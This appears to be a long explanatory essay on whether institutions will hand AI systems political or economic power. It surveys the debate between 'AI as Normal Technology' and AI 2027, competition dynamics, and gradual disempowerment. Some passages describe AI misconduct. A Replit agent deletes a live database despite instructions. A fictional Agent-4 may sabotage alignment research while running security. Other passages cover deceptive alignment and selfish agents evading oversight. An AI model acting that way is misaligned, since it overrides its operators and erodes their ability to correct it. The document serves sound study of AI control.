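# Whether AI systems will be given enough political or economic power for their intellect to matter

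## What it means for an intellect to have power

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a good deal of the intellectual work that people do. How much this changes society depends partly on how good the systems are and partly on whether governments, armed forces and companies act on their output. A program that outperforms every official in a ministry has no effect there if the officials don't read its reports. Researchers disagree about how often institutions will let AI systems make important decisions, and about how much would follow if they did.

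A large American city faced a small version of this problem in 2016. Its health inspectors had to visit every food establishment at least twice a year but reached only about 40% of them, so their choice of which to visit mattered. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022, preliminary draft) describes how the city tried two computer rankings alongside the inspectors' own. One averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other was a machine-learning model that also used data from the review site Yelp. The city gave each inspector a list that mixed the top picks from all three rankings in random order, and asked them to work down it. It did not tell the inspectors that algorithms had supplied some of the names.

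The algorithms were much better at finding restaurants with violations. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 violation points, a score that gives serious faults more weight, and the algorithms' picks averaged about five points more. Yet the inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that they alone had put in the top 20, and only 27% to 29% of those that a single algorithm had put there. When asked why, they mostly cited driving distance, but they had often passed over an algorithm's pick that was closer than their next stop. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), who published the finished study under the same title, conclude that the inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to serve the department's other goals, without improving outcomes.

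The city may have missed a smaller gain than the gap suggests, because nobody knows how clean the unvisited restaurants were. An average of past violations is also hardly an intellect, though it did about as well as the machine-learning model. Still, the advice was better than the inspectors' own judgement, and the city missed most of its benefit.

### Capability, power and authority

*Capability* is what an AI system can do when people let it try. *Power* is the ability to change what happens in the world, through decisions, money, office, force or influence over people. The city's rankings had some capability, since they found dirty kitchens, but they had very little power.

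*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes power over someone, which is the ability to get a person to do what they otherwise would not, from power to do things, which is the capacity for a broad range of actions. A system can have the first without much of the second. For example, a program that decides loan applications has power over the applicants, because its refusals send them elsewhere, but it can only approve or refuse. Money is an example of power to do things, because it helps with almost any aim.

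*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may defer to the top executives, who in turn often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. In the paper's model, this happens because a superior who knows little about a proposal accepts it for fear of picking something worse. The city's inspectors held and used both kinds of authority, whereas an official who signs whatever an AI system recommends keeps only formal authority.

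*Deployment scope* is which decisions an AI system takes part in, how many there are, and how much is at stake in them. Scope must be kept separate from authority because a system can have complete control over something trivial.

### Five grades of power

Institutions can give an AI system more or less freedom to act. A rough way to sort these arrangements is by what happens if the person in charge does nothing.

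| Grade | If the person does nothing | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| A tool consulted at will | Nothing happens, because nobody has asked the system anything | A driver opens a navigation app on an unfamiliar road |
| A regular adviser | The advice arrives and has no effect | A shop manager reads a sales forecast every Monday before ordering stock |
| A default that a person may overturn | The AI's choice takes effect | A spam filter moves an email to the junk folder, and the owner may fetch it back |
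| A delegated decision | The AI's choice takes effect, and no person makes the choice again | A bank's fraud check declines a card at the till |
| An office or resources in the AI's own name | The AI keeps the means to make further choices | A shopping agent spends from a prepaid balance (the nearest common case) |

The last row has no true everyday example. The shopping agent's balance belongs to a customer, who can close the account at any time. An AI system would fully reach this grade if it had, for example, a vote on a company's board or an account that no person could empty. This is a large step up from a delegated decision, because an owner or office-holder can use what it has to get more, and others must go through some procedure to take it away.

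An AI system can have more or less power than its formal role suggests. The city meant its list to work roughly as a default, which inspectors would follow from top to bottom, but they treated it as advice. The opposite happened in bail courts. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied algorithmic recommendations that judges were free to reject, and found that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 50% in marginal cases. She attributes this partly to judges losing less reputation if someone they release on an algorithm's recommendation is then rearrested for violence. The judges kept their formal authority, but some of the real authority had moved to the algorithm. Measuring an AI system's power therefore requires looking beyond the formal rules to how decisions change when its output changes.

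Grade and scope also have to be considered together. A spam filter has a higher grade than a system that briefs a general every morning, but the briefing may matter far more.

### A loan office

A made-up example shows how these pieces combine. A bank makes 1,000 loan decisions a month. On average, a decision is worth 200 pounds more to the bank when the clerk follows the AI system's choice than when the clerk decides alone. The monthly gain is then

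number of decisions × share in which the clerk follows the AI × improvement per decision.

If the clerks follow the system in 5% of cases, the gain is 1,000 × 0.05 × 200 = 10,000 pounds, compared with 180,000 pounds if they follow it in 90%. If the system chooses no better than a clerk, the improvement per decision is zero, so the gain is zero however often the clerks follow it.

The share of decisions followed measures a system's real authority, and the improvement per decision measures what its intellect adds once somebody acts on it. Arguments about AI often conflate the two, though each needs its own evidence. Because the quantities multiply, the effect of changing one depends on the size of the other. Suppose the bank buys a system twice as good, so that each followed decision gains 400 pounds, but the clerks still follow only 5% of its choices. The monthly gain rises by 10,000 pounds.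 Keeping the old system and raising the share to 90% would have added 170,000. Greater authority also increases the harm from a bad system. One that chooses 200 pounds worse than the clerks costs the bank 10,000 pounds a month if they follow 5% of its choices, and 180,000 if they follow 90%.

The sum treats every followed case as an average case. A clerk who could tell when the system was wrong would do best by overruling it in those cases and following it in the rest. Some people can do this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked and reacted less to striking events. Following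 the algorithm more often would therefore have improved the decisions of nine judges in ten and worsened those of the tenth, so a court that wants the best results needs a way to identify the judges who outperform the algorithm.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

While AI systems were plainly worse than officials at officials' work, it hardly mattered which of them held authority. This reason for ignoring the question is getting weaker. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model can be expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's first paper on the measure, in March 2025, covered models released since 2019 and found that this length had grown exponentially. By the middle of 2026, the test could no longer reliably measure the best models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*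 reports that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that the exponential trend continued on some capabilities. Some forecasters extend METR's trend with scores from the Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number.

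These measures are most informative about work where a computer can check the answer. AI models did poorly on the tasks in METR's update that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI agents also do poorly on long professional tasks. When the research firm SemiAnalysis tested agents in 11 fields with a limit of eight hours a task, the best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that every model scored zero in law, though safety filters lowered some of the overall scores. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data on use inside OpenAI and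 Google that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening.

A capability chart doesn't readily show how much an AI system would improve each decision. A bank can eventually score the system against its clerks on loans, because each loan ends in repayment or default. But a decision about whom to appoint, or whether to sign a treaty, may never get a score that everyone accepts, and most political power lies in decisions like these. AI systems may well be good at them, but present tests can't show it.

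### An early case for refusal

Some people would withhold certain decisions from computers even if the computers' scores were excellent. Joseph Weizenbaum, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology computer scientist who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, argued for this in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He accepted, in a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023), that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements. He allowed that some of those decisions might even be correct, but said computers would make them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

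Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* distinguishes deciding from choosing. In Just Tech's summary, deciding is a computation that can eventually be programmed, while choosing comes from judgement, which includes emotions and other non-mathematical factors. Weizenbaum also had a more practical worry. He wrote in 1972 that when a machine gives the verdict, no human is responsible for it any longer and people lose any basis for challenging it.

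In the terms of the loan office example, Weizenbaum would fix the share at zero for some kinds of decision, however large the improvement per decision became. The bail findings make his position harder to defend than it was in 1976, since most of those judges did about as well as chance when they overrode the algorithm. But his objection did not depend on accuracy. A defendant can demand a judge's reasons and appeal against them, and a judge can lose office for bad ones. His "always and necessarily" looks too strong here, because an AI system might one day give reasons that a court could hold it to. His argument concerns what people ought to do, so it doesn't predict what banks, ministries and armies will do when refusal costs them 180,000 pounds a month.

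### Four views

People disagree mainly about what will happen. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who distinguish capability from power in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect institutions to keep power from AI, so that control stays mainly with people and organisations even when the systems are far more advanced than today's. Others expect competition to give AI power, because a company or an army that waits for a person's approval may lose to a rival that doesn't. Sceptics about the value of intelligence think that intellect adds little even with power, since better thinking can't remove many of the obstacles to getting things done. Some of those who worry most about AI think that a sufficiently capable system could take power without being given it.

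## The view that institutions will keep power from AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades and through the choices of people and organisations. They offer the phrase as a description of today's AI, a forecast and a recommendation. Someone can accept the recommendation but not the forecast, agreeing that institutions ought to withhold power from AI systems while doubting that institutions will.

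### Capability, power and loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by setting intelligence aside. What matters about a technology, they argue, is how it affects people's power to modify their environment. Modern humans differ little from their distant ancestors in biology, yet they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one more tool. The comparison that counts is therefore between an AI system and people who are using AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which the system alone would be the more intelligent of the two. They grant that chess is an exception, since a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program, but they think few real tasks reward raw speed in this way. (They predict, for instance, that AI won't meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading someone to act against their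 own interests.)

The fear of losing control over AI assumes that rising capability gives AI systems more power, and that systems with enough power slip out of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising, so preventing loss of control means blocking one of these two steps. People who expect superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, tend to doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power. They focus on *alignment*, giving AI systems aims that match people's, so that even a powerful system would be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much less from alignment. They would block the first step, by keeping AI systems from holding much power however capable they become.

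How plausible this view is depends on how AI systems get power. Before an AI system can influence treatment in a hospital, people have to buy it, connect it to patient records and tell the staff to act on its output, and each of them can refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many such refusals and delays.

### Why they expect slow adoption

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes four things that people often merge when they discuss AI progress. *Invention* produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. *Innovation* turns methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or a firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider spread, which may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. An AI laboratory can double its pace of invention without legislatures changing the law any faster. The gains from electricity, for example, barely showed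 up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners got little from electric power until they had rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of predictive optimisation, their term for using machine learning to predict what will happen to a person, or what the person will do, and making decisions about them on that basis. Examples include predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime or whether a child will suffer maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical methods, chiefly regression, which adds up a small set of weighted factors. Few used more complex methods, and none used transformers, the design behind today's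 language models. They argue that the main reason is safety, because it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in conditions its developers didn't test.

Their best example is a tool for warning doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool, made by the patient-records software company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That input predicts sepsis very well in old records, because a doctor who prescribes antibiotics for sepsis has already noticed it. The tool's accuracy in tests therefore came partly from diagnoses doctors had already made, when a warning would no longer have been useful.

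These cases are good evidence that institutions are slow to use complex models for judging people, but weaker evidence that they keep power from computers. A weighted sum of a few factors has hardly any intellect, yet organisations let such sums influence decisions about crime and child protection, and these uses have proliferated, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The hospitals did install the sepsis tool, and its faults became clear in use. The organisations seem to have wanted a formula they could understand and test. If methods for interpreting and auditing complex models improve, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, this obstacle will shrink.

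The difficulty of learning government work by trial and error looks like a more durable obstacle. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, as better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But the process took more than two decades because each round put people at risk. Much of what governments do would be slow to learn for the same reason, and an AI system could not learn to run a ministry through repeated failure. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so a system may have to learn it separately in each of them.

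### Control without approving every act

Institutions can keep power from AI without having a person approve everything it does. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such approval would work, because it loses most of the benefit of automation. Either the reviewer starts approving everything without checking, or the firm loses business to a less careful rival. At the opposite extreme, a firm could leave all safety decisions to the AI system and hope its developers aligned it well. Engineers have many options in between, most of them from older fields. Auditors can test a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring software can watch for odd behaviour and alert a person only when it finds some. A circuit breaker stops the system when a measurement passes a set limit. Under the security rule of *least privilege*, a program gets access only to what its task requires.

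Suppose a city uses AI to pay housing benefit. The system might approve ordinary claims by itself and send doubtful ones to a clerk. It would have access only to the benefits fund, and it would stop if a day's payments passed a ceiling. The system would have real authority over thousands of claims, but officials would keep control of its scope. Institutions can therefore keep power from AI in this sense while delegating a great deal to it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them.

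The arrangement lasts only as long as the officials don't raise the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be constantly tempted to let AI systems do bigger tasks from start to finish. But they think poorly controlled AI will be too error-prone to make business sense, and that this will discourage people from giving in to the temptation.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars, where they believe companies' attitudes to safety helped determine how they fared. Waymo, which reportedly had a strong safety culture, expanded cautiously and had the best safety outcomes. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse outcomes, lost its licence and by April 2025 was about to shut down. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and the company had to sell it. Tesla, often accused of using customers as test subjects, was dealing with lawsuits and regulators, and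 Narayanan and Kapoor thought it too early to judge how much this would hurt the company.

Four companies are a small sample, and the market wasn't the only cause of the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the role of regulation as small but helpful, yet they also say Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. They give social media as a counterexample. Competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, and neither customers nor regulators did much to penalise the companies for any resulting harm. They attribute the difference partly to how easily people can trace harm to its source. Anyone can see which car hit a pedestrian, whereas researchers still dispute how recommendation algorithms affect users. Harm from many political decisions is also hard to trace. If a ministry followed bad AI advice on school funding,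 the damage might take ten years to appear and would have many other possible causes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on organisations extending trust in steps. If a robot steals paperclips because somebody asked for them "as quickly as possible", its owner will switch it off before it gets the chance to run a factory. This works if good behaviour in small matters predicts good behaviour in large ones, but it would fail if a system behaved well only until it had power, behaviour which researchers call *deceptive alignment*. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to help catch it.

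### Reliability and the later case

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the argument in a way that depends less on how good AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving itself. A model that made itself ten times better at diagnosis still wouldn't have a licence to practise medicine. They also argue that a new model, whether disappointing or impressive, shouldn't change anyone's view of the thesis. In 2026 Narayanan still expected the transformation to take decades, according to Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, and that October he presented the view again in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

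The two have also tried to measure one reason for institutions to hold back. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper that Narayanan co-wrote, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and scored them with twelve measures besides accuracy. One of these is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds, its consistency on that task is

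(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in 90% of runs scores 0.64, and one that succeeds in half scores 0. An office can plan around an agent that always fails by giving the task to a person. Another measure is how often an agent was more confident in a task it completed than in one it failed. This matters to the loan clerk from the earlier example, who needs some sign of when to overrule the AI system.

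Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. They left safety out of the overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. A hospital or a tax office therefore has good reason to distrust a rising accuracy score. However, the study used only two benchmarks, which can't represent all office work, and its models date from before the second half of 2026. The paper's examples show that low reliability doesn't stop some organisations from giving agents access too early. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

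### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman soon afterwards. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users of AI, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Even the boldest hospitals are cautious users. Installing a sepsis tool took a medical director, long meetings, a large payment and staff training, but a doctor can open a chatbot without the hospital's approval. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and one of its members, himself a doctor, describes colleagues typing in a treatment plan and asking what they had missed.

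Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deployment is different from diffusion, and that what matters is how many people use a system, for how long and for what. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Much of the other use was mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. They add that even an unreliable system can help a doctor catch errors, and that malpractice law and professional codes discourage doctors from handing it the decision. The 76% and 12% figures must come from different questions or very different groups of doctors. Neither measures how often a chatbot changed a treatment, which would show whether it had any real authority.

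The AI Futures Project points out that hours of use can greatly understate AI's power. In April 2025, several news outlets reported that AI might have determined the rates of President Trump's new tariffs, since four popular chatbots recommended much the same calculation when people asked them for one. The government denied it but wouldn't name who had done the calculation. The resemblance is suggestive but far from proof. Still, a chatbot could have supplied the formula in one session, which a survey of working hours would hardly have registered.

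Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer to the claim that the most aggressive users set the pace, which is that Cruise and Uber were aggressive and lost. The AI Futures Project can reply that politics works differently from the car business. It notes that some archives still resist computers, but considers this less important than the fact that the official at the top "got elected because he was really good at using Twitter". I find neither answer sufficient alone.

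Boldness seems most likely to be rewarded where the benefits come quickly and the harm is hard to trace, which is truer of an election campaign than of a taxi service.

The AI Futures Project's case rests mostly on three adopters: AI laboratories, government and the military. Laboratories face little regulation and are skilled at using AI, so the usual causes of delay hardly apply to them. The group expects that a superintelligence, if the laboratories built one, would help overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles outside the laboratory would remain. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Their *At a glance* also lists an August 2026 essay arguing, on early evidence from two case studies, that AI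 agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. That defence depends on the limits of current AI, so a better model could invalidate it.

The AI Futures Project sees a feedback loop in government, because officials who consult AI systems also write the rules for them. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt AI at a moderate pace. They criticise the New York chatbot as a case of moving too fast, but warn that an over-cautious state may lose basic functions to less accountable private firms. They leave military AI out of their essay, saying it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. The AI Futures Project objects that armed forces are central to any arms race, and that a government whose military depends on civilian AI companies may hesitate to restrain those companies. The objection is sound, because the essay discusses hospitals and car companies but gives no reason to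 expect restraint from armies.

Criminals don't wait for institutional approval either. Thompson (2026) discussed whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, and Kapoor and Narayanan replied that month in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. By their account, Thompson accepted their view that AI will affect jobs slowly, but not their view of the risks. They agree that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Their remedy is resilience, which means better defences for places such as hospitals and power grids. This requires passing legislation, providing money and getting agencies to cooperate, and they admit that the American government is bad at all three. The slow institutions that may keep AI systems out of high office will therefore also be slow to build these defences.

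### What both camps agreed on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out the beliefs the two camps share. Much of it depends on the idea of *strong AGI*, AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. Until strong AGI exists, both camps expect AI to spread fairly gradually, as industries become convinced that it is reliable enough to take over tasks. This is a concession from the *AI 2027* authors, whose earlier reply had called AI apparently the fastest-spreading technology ever. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that if anyone developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. They doubt this will happen because they think building such a system would require long experience in the real world. The three *AI 2027* authors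 gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

The statement's shared prediction that AI before strong AGI wouldn't be able to operate autonomously for long periods soon looked less secure. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticised it sharply, noting that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. Yet they accepted that the experiment added to mounting evidence that agents can do certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help. This doesn't contradict their thesis, which never depended on AI being weak. But as agents become able to work alone for longer, people will be more tempted to remove the supervisors.

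The camps agreed almost completely about power. They all regard alignment as unsolved, so they want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to give none of them enough power to cause a catastrophe. A heading in Asterisk's statement says that AIs must not make important decisions or control critical systems, but the text beneath it says only that current AIs should not have *autonomous* control over critical systems, including in extreme cases data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making. A chatbot that advises a minister doesn't break this rule, even if the minister follows all its advice.

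A footnote in *AI 2027* says that it may make sense to hand important responsibilities and decisions to AI systems in the future, once somebody has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned, adequately controlled, or both. *AI 2027* therefore allows that the ban could end, but said that nobody was close to the level of assurance that would justify ending it. Weizenbaum would have refused to hand over some of those decisions whatever the evidence.

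## The view that competition will hand power to AI

Both camps want people to withhold power from AI systems, but competition may make this difficult. If their rivals don't do the same, people may hand over power they would rather keep, because being the only ones to keep it would put them at too great a disadvantage. This could happen even if nobody wants AI systems in charge and no AI system seeks power.

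### Two firms and a review rule

Suppose two firms, A and B, compete for the same customers and use AI to set prices, choose suppliers and draft contracts. Each firm can either keep human review, which requires a person to approve the AI's proposals, or drop that review. The table gives made-up yearly profits in millions of pounds, with firm A's first.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
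| **A keeps review** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **A drops review** | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

If B keeps review, A earns 10 by keeping it too and 14 by dropping it. If B drops review, A earns 4 by keeping it and 7 by dropping it. A therefore earns more by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both drop it and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms' directors may foresee this result and regret it, but neither firm can avoid it alone.

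A regulator can give both firms a reason to keep review by fining any firm that drops it. Suppose the fine is 5 million pounds a year. If B keeps review, A earns 9 million by dropping it and 10 million by keeping it. If B drops review, A earns 2 million by dropping it too and 4 million by keeping it. Both firms therefore keep review, and neither pays the fine. Any fine above 4 million pounds would have the same effect.

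If firm B moves to a country with no such rule, it drops review because it no longer faces a fine. A keeps review because it earns 4 with it and 2 without it, while B earns 14. A person still approves A's decisions, as the law intended, but B can spend its extra profit on expanding, and as A loses customers, people review a smaller share of the market's decisions. A's owners also have a reason to lobby against the fine, since they would earn 7 instead of 4 without it. The two governments are then in much the same position as the two firms were, with no regulator above them. A government can require human review of foreign manufacturers that want to sell in its market, but it can't impose that condition on a foreign army.

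Firms that compete for many years have another way out. Suppose each keeps review for as long as the other does, and drops it for good after the first breach. A firm that breaks the arrangement gains 4 once and loses 3 in every later year. If it values next year's profit at *δ* times this year's, keeping review pays when

3*δ* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 4, which means *δ* ≥ 4/7.

Two reasonably patient firms could therefore keep human review without any law, provided each can see what the other is doing. This is difficult, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a clerk reads a file or just signs it. The arrangement also fails if a firm believes that a short lead will win it the whole market permanently, since it then expects no later competition.

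The game assumes that dropping review is profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes for this to be true. Mistakes that cost a firm 5 million a year would remove the dilemma, just as the fine would. The case for a forced handover therefore depends on each decision-maker gaining a lot by delegating, and the size of that gain is a separate matter from competition.

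### Selection without a decision

The directors in this game think ahead, but Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition can have a similar effect even if directors don't. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions: companies will set up AI agents for different jobs under stricter or looser rules, developers will build new agents from old ones, and the agents that work best will spread.

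The same logic applies to the companies. Suppose that firms that keep human review make half the decisions in a market and grow by 2% a year, while firms that have dropped it make the other half and grow by 10%. If the number of decisions each firm makes grows at the same rate as the firm, the firms without review will make 82% of the decisions after 20 years, even if no firm changes its policy on review.

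Hendrycks also describes how a firm might come to drop review. At first, people check the AI's output carefully. After months or years with nothing to correct, the firm saves money by no longer checking. It then sets vaguer tasks. If the AI has produced good advertisements for a year from detailed instructions, the firm may find it more efficient just to ask for a new campaign. To let the AI carry out its plans, the firm may give it access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems, and the power to hire and fire. Each step looks sensible given the AI's good record, and by the end an AI that began as something like an adviser is close to holding resources in its own name.

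Hendrycks goes further and expects selection to favour *selfish* agents, meaning agents whose behaviour spreads them at other people's expense, whether or not they intend anything. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build successors that are more intelligent but harder to interpret, because this reduces human control.

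The claim about selfishness is harder to defend than the claim about handover. In one of Hendrycks's own examples, the web browser Internet Explorer died out because it was slow, insecure and increasingly incompatible with websites, while Chrome spread by offering features that people wanted. Selection by customers can therefore favour products that serve them. Hendrycks points out that merely *appearing* useful also helps a product spread, which is a serious worry wherever customers can't check the work. But the argument about competition doesn't depend on AI systems being selfish, because people could hand power to them even if they weren't.

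### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) asks what would happen to a society in which firms, governments and audiences all moved in this direction. The title refers to the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI. The argument starts from two reasons why large institutions serve ordinary people as well as they do: people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere, and the institutions have never been able to work without people. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more, and think it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

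In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI systems do that work more cheaply, less of the money will go to workers, and firms will have less reason to produce what workers want.

Several pressures besides direct competition push firms to replace people with AI. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a person takes years to train. Employing a person brings minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, which have few equivalents for AI systems. When people expect AI to take over a task, they stop learning to do it, which makes firms more dependent on AI. The early stages might feel like a boom. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes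 over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last.

Governments also depend on people to pay taxes, run offices, and follow orders as police and soldiers. This gives people some hold over even a dictator, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live largely on income such as oil money, as examples of governments that need their citizens less and answer to them less. AI could one day generate the tax revenue and replace the clerks and soldiers. Rulers might also prefer AI officials, which (if the rulers can control them) don't take bribes or build up a following. Elections could continue and politicians would keep their formal authority, but they would lose much of their real authority as they increasingly asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means.

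Dependence on labour can't fully explain why states serve people. Democracies pay pensions to millions who no longer work, which suggests that voting gives people some influence even when the state doesn't need their labour. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote in states that still need everybody else's work and taxes, so nobody has tested how well voting protects people when the state needs hardly anyone's work or taxes. The rentier states come closest to a test, but they differ from other countries in many ways besides their oil.

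Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Ideas have always needed people to carry them, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Their small early example is Sydney, a volatile and hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of the training data for later models, and other companies' models easily took on the same character. Because people did the posting, the example shows only that machines can help a cultural pattern survive.

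### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues think that using a healthy institution to repair a failing one would move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the state could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes, so it would gain leverage over them and they would lose leverage over it. The AI companies could also spend part of their wealth on changing the policy and public opinion. Rules against harmful AI-made culture have a similar drawback, because they give the state more control over what people read and say.

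Kulveit and colleagues still recommend limits, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, and taxes on AI revenue. They expect most of these to be stopgaps. The more a limit costs, the more people gain by evading it, and if only some countries adopt the limits, the countries with the strongest economies may end up being those whose people have the least power. Firm B's country has the same problem, and Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for solving it.

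*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) estimates how long a similar decline would take. It argues that institutions cut human deliberation because it slows them down, which makes officials worse at judging for themselves and so makes the next cut look reasonable. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 if institutions adopt some common safeguards. These figures come from the simulation's assumptions, not from the records of real institutions, so they are weak evidence about timing.

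### The handover in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025) imagines the handover inside a single company over a few months. OpenBrain, a fictional American AI laboratory, starts asking a model called Agent-3 for advice on strategy, including how to allocate resources and manage relations with the government. The staff are sceptical at first but defer to Agent-3 more as it builds a strong record on short-term decisions. It is less helpful where results are hard to evaluate, because its advice tends to be what people want to hear. People also need several days to check the work it does in a day.

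By September 2027 Agent-3's successor, Agent-4, has significant control over OpenBrain's daily operations. It also runs the company's cybersecurity, because it is a superhuman hacker and the company fears Chinese spies. Then Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, finds signs that it may be sabotaging alignment research. The safety team wants to take Agent-4 out of use and go back to Agent-3. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, and they fear that a pause would give China the lead because a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

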